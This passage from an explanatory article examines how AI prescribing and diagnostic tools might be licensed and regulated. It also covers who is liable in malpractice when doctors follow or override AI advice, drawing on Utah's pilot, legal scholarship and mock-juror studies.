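The comparison with doctors has limits, though. Even after an AI passes an exam, its developer can replace the underlying model overnight, so a licence would have to cover a particular version or require the developer to repeat the tests after each major change. A board might also hesitate to suspend an AI, because that could leave thousands of patients without a prescriber on the same day, many more than suspending one doctor would. If each state set its own exam, developers could start in the state with the easiest one.

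Among other concerns about Utah's pilot, Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello wrote in JAMA Health Forum that the contract left it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable if its AI's mistakes injured patients. Utah has since updated the pilot's terms to clarify liability. The state itself accepts no liability, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, although it can remove a company from the program at any time.

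Mello's other concern was "scope creep", in which a vendor wins acceptance for a tool and then changes it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. The October pilots are not quite an example, because Nolla's first prescriptions come under a separate agreement that the state announced. The risk is greater within an existing agreement, where a vendor might add a few drugs at a time or relax the rule for passing cases to a doctor. A regulator could guard against this by listing in advance which changes require new evidence.

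### When the doctor and the AI disagree, and a patient sues

A patient who sues a US doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused harm. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so the table shows how existing principles would probably apply.

| | Doctor follows wrong advice | Doctor overrides right advice |
|---|---|---|
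| Doctor | Liable if a competent doctor would have rejected the advice | Liable if a competent doctor would have accepted it |
| Hospital | Answers for doctors it employs, and for its own carelessness in choosing or monitoring the AI | Answers for doctors it employs, and for conditions that made the mistake likely, such as too little time |
| Developer | May be liable for a defect or an inadequate warning, but can argue that the doctor made the decision | Usually not liable, unless poor design led the doctor to dismiss the advice |

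A doctor's liability depends on what a competent doctor would have done, and whether the AI was right does not settle that. In a 2019 JAMA article, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered an AI that correctly recommends a much higher dose of a cancer drug than doctors normally give. A doctor who gives the usual dose is probably safe from a lawsuit even if the patient dies, while one who follows the AI takes a legal risk if anything goes wrong. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which loses much of the benefit of an AI that outperforms them.

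A doctor's involvement gives developers some protection. For drugs and many devices, US courts have held that a manufacturer's duty is to warn the doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient. US courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, but the EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly include it.

### How jurors judge an override

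In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how ordinary people might decide such cases. They gave about 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI advised a doctor on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their view of the doctor. Jurors may be more tolerant of doctors who follow unusual advice than Price and his co-authors feared.

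In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. About 50% sided with the patient if an AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% did if the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Participants tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

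The clinician in the earlier example reviews an AI that is wrong in 20% of cases. In 100 cases, she corrects six of its errors and wrongly overrides four of its correct answers. Suppose all ten cases concern brain bleeds, each missed bleed leads to a trial, and each juror's opinion counts as a share of a verdict. Based on the figures above, her four wrong overrides would lead to 2.9 verdicts against her. If she had accepted every answer, the six errors she corrected would have led to 3.0. Her review prevents two missed bleeds and leaves her legal risk almost unchanged.

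Patients whom a doctor saves by overriding the AI have no reason to sue, so courts see only the overrides that harmed someone. A doctor who knows this may stop overriding the AI unless she is nearly certain it is wrong, and she will then correct fewer of its errors.

Real juries might behave differently, because the participants in these experiments read a short case description and answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or other jurors. Most malpractice claims also end before a verdict. But doctors respond to the risk they perceive, so even an exaggerated fear of juries could change how they use AI. A hospital could reduce that fear by recording the AI's false-alarm rate and the doctor's reasons for each override, as evidence the doctor could use in court.

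### Could malpractice law push doctors out?

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argued that malpractice law could eventually require doctors to use AI. The standard of care changes as better methods appear, so once an AI is demonstrably better at a diagnosis, a doctor who doesn't use it may be negligent.

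They argue that doctors will then find it risky to disagree with the AI. A hospital paying for both a doctor and the AI will ask what the doctor adds, and its insurer may prefer that she not interfere. The hospital could save money by letting the AI diagnose alone. Lawsuits and costs could therefore push doctors out of diagnosis without anyone deciding that they should leave.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau thought this could make medicine worse in the long run, even if the AI was better at first. Doctors would lose the skill to check it. Later systems would also have fewer new human diagnoses to train on, so an AI might learn from its own past answers and repeat its mistakes. They therefore proposed changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved in diagnosis.

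The 2026 JAMA article on autonomous AI predicts a similar future but welcomes it for some tasks. The difference is partly about whether AI needs people to keep improving, which depends on the task. A cancer-detecting AI can learn from new biopsy results even if no radiologist reads the scans, but an AI that learns from doctors' opinions has no such independent source of answers.

The legal step in the argument is also uncertain. In many US states, the standard of care depends heavily on what doctors customarily do, so AI might have to become common practice before ignoring it counted as negligence. Even then, a duty to use AI would not necessarily require doctors to follow its advice. A court could expect a radiologist to run the software and still accept her reasons for rejecting a flag, though the experiments with mock jurors suggest that such a decision may be hard to defend in practice.

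If the law comes to require AI, it should do so only for patients for whom the AI is better than doctors. A hospital that knows its AI does worse for one group of patients would be wrong to use the AI's average result to discipline a doctor who overrode it for a patient in that group.

### Blame without control

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. In her account, a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

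A doctor who must sign off on an AI's output can easily end up answerable for mistakes she had little power to prevent. The developer decides how the AI works, and the hospital decides how many outputs she has to check in an hour. If she has 30 seconds for each one and no information about where the AI fails, she is unlikely to catch its mistakes.

Abràmoff and colleagues proposed that the maker be liable for a system that acts alone, but that the doctor remain liable when the AI only assists her. A company could then reduce its own liability by adding a doctor's approval that doesn't improve the system's performance.

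One remedy would be to make each party liable for what it controls. The developer would pay for defects in the AI, the hospital for giving its doctors too little time or ignoring known failures, and the doctor for carelessness she could realistically have avoided. This could make lawsuits longer, because a patient might have to prove who was at fault before receiving anything. The patient could instead claim against the hospital alone, and the hospital could recover from the developer under their contract. Large hospitals could probably negotiate such contracts, but a small clinic might have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.
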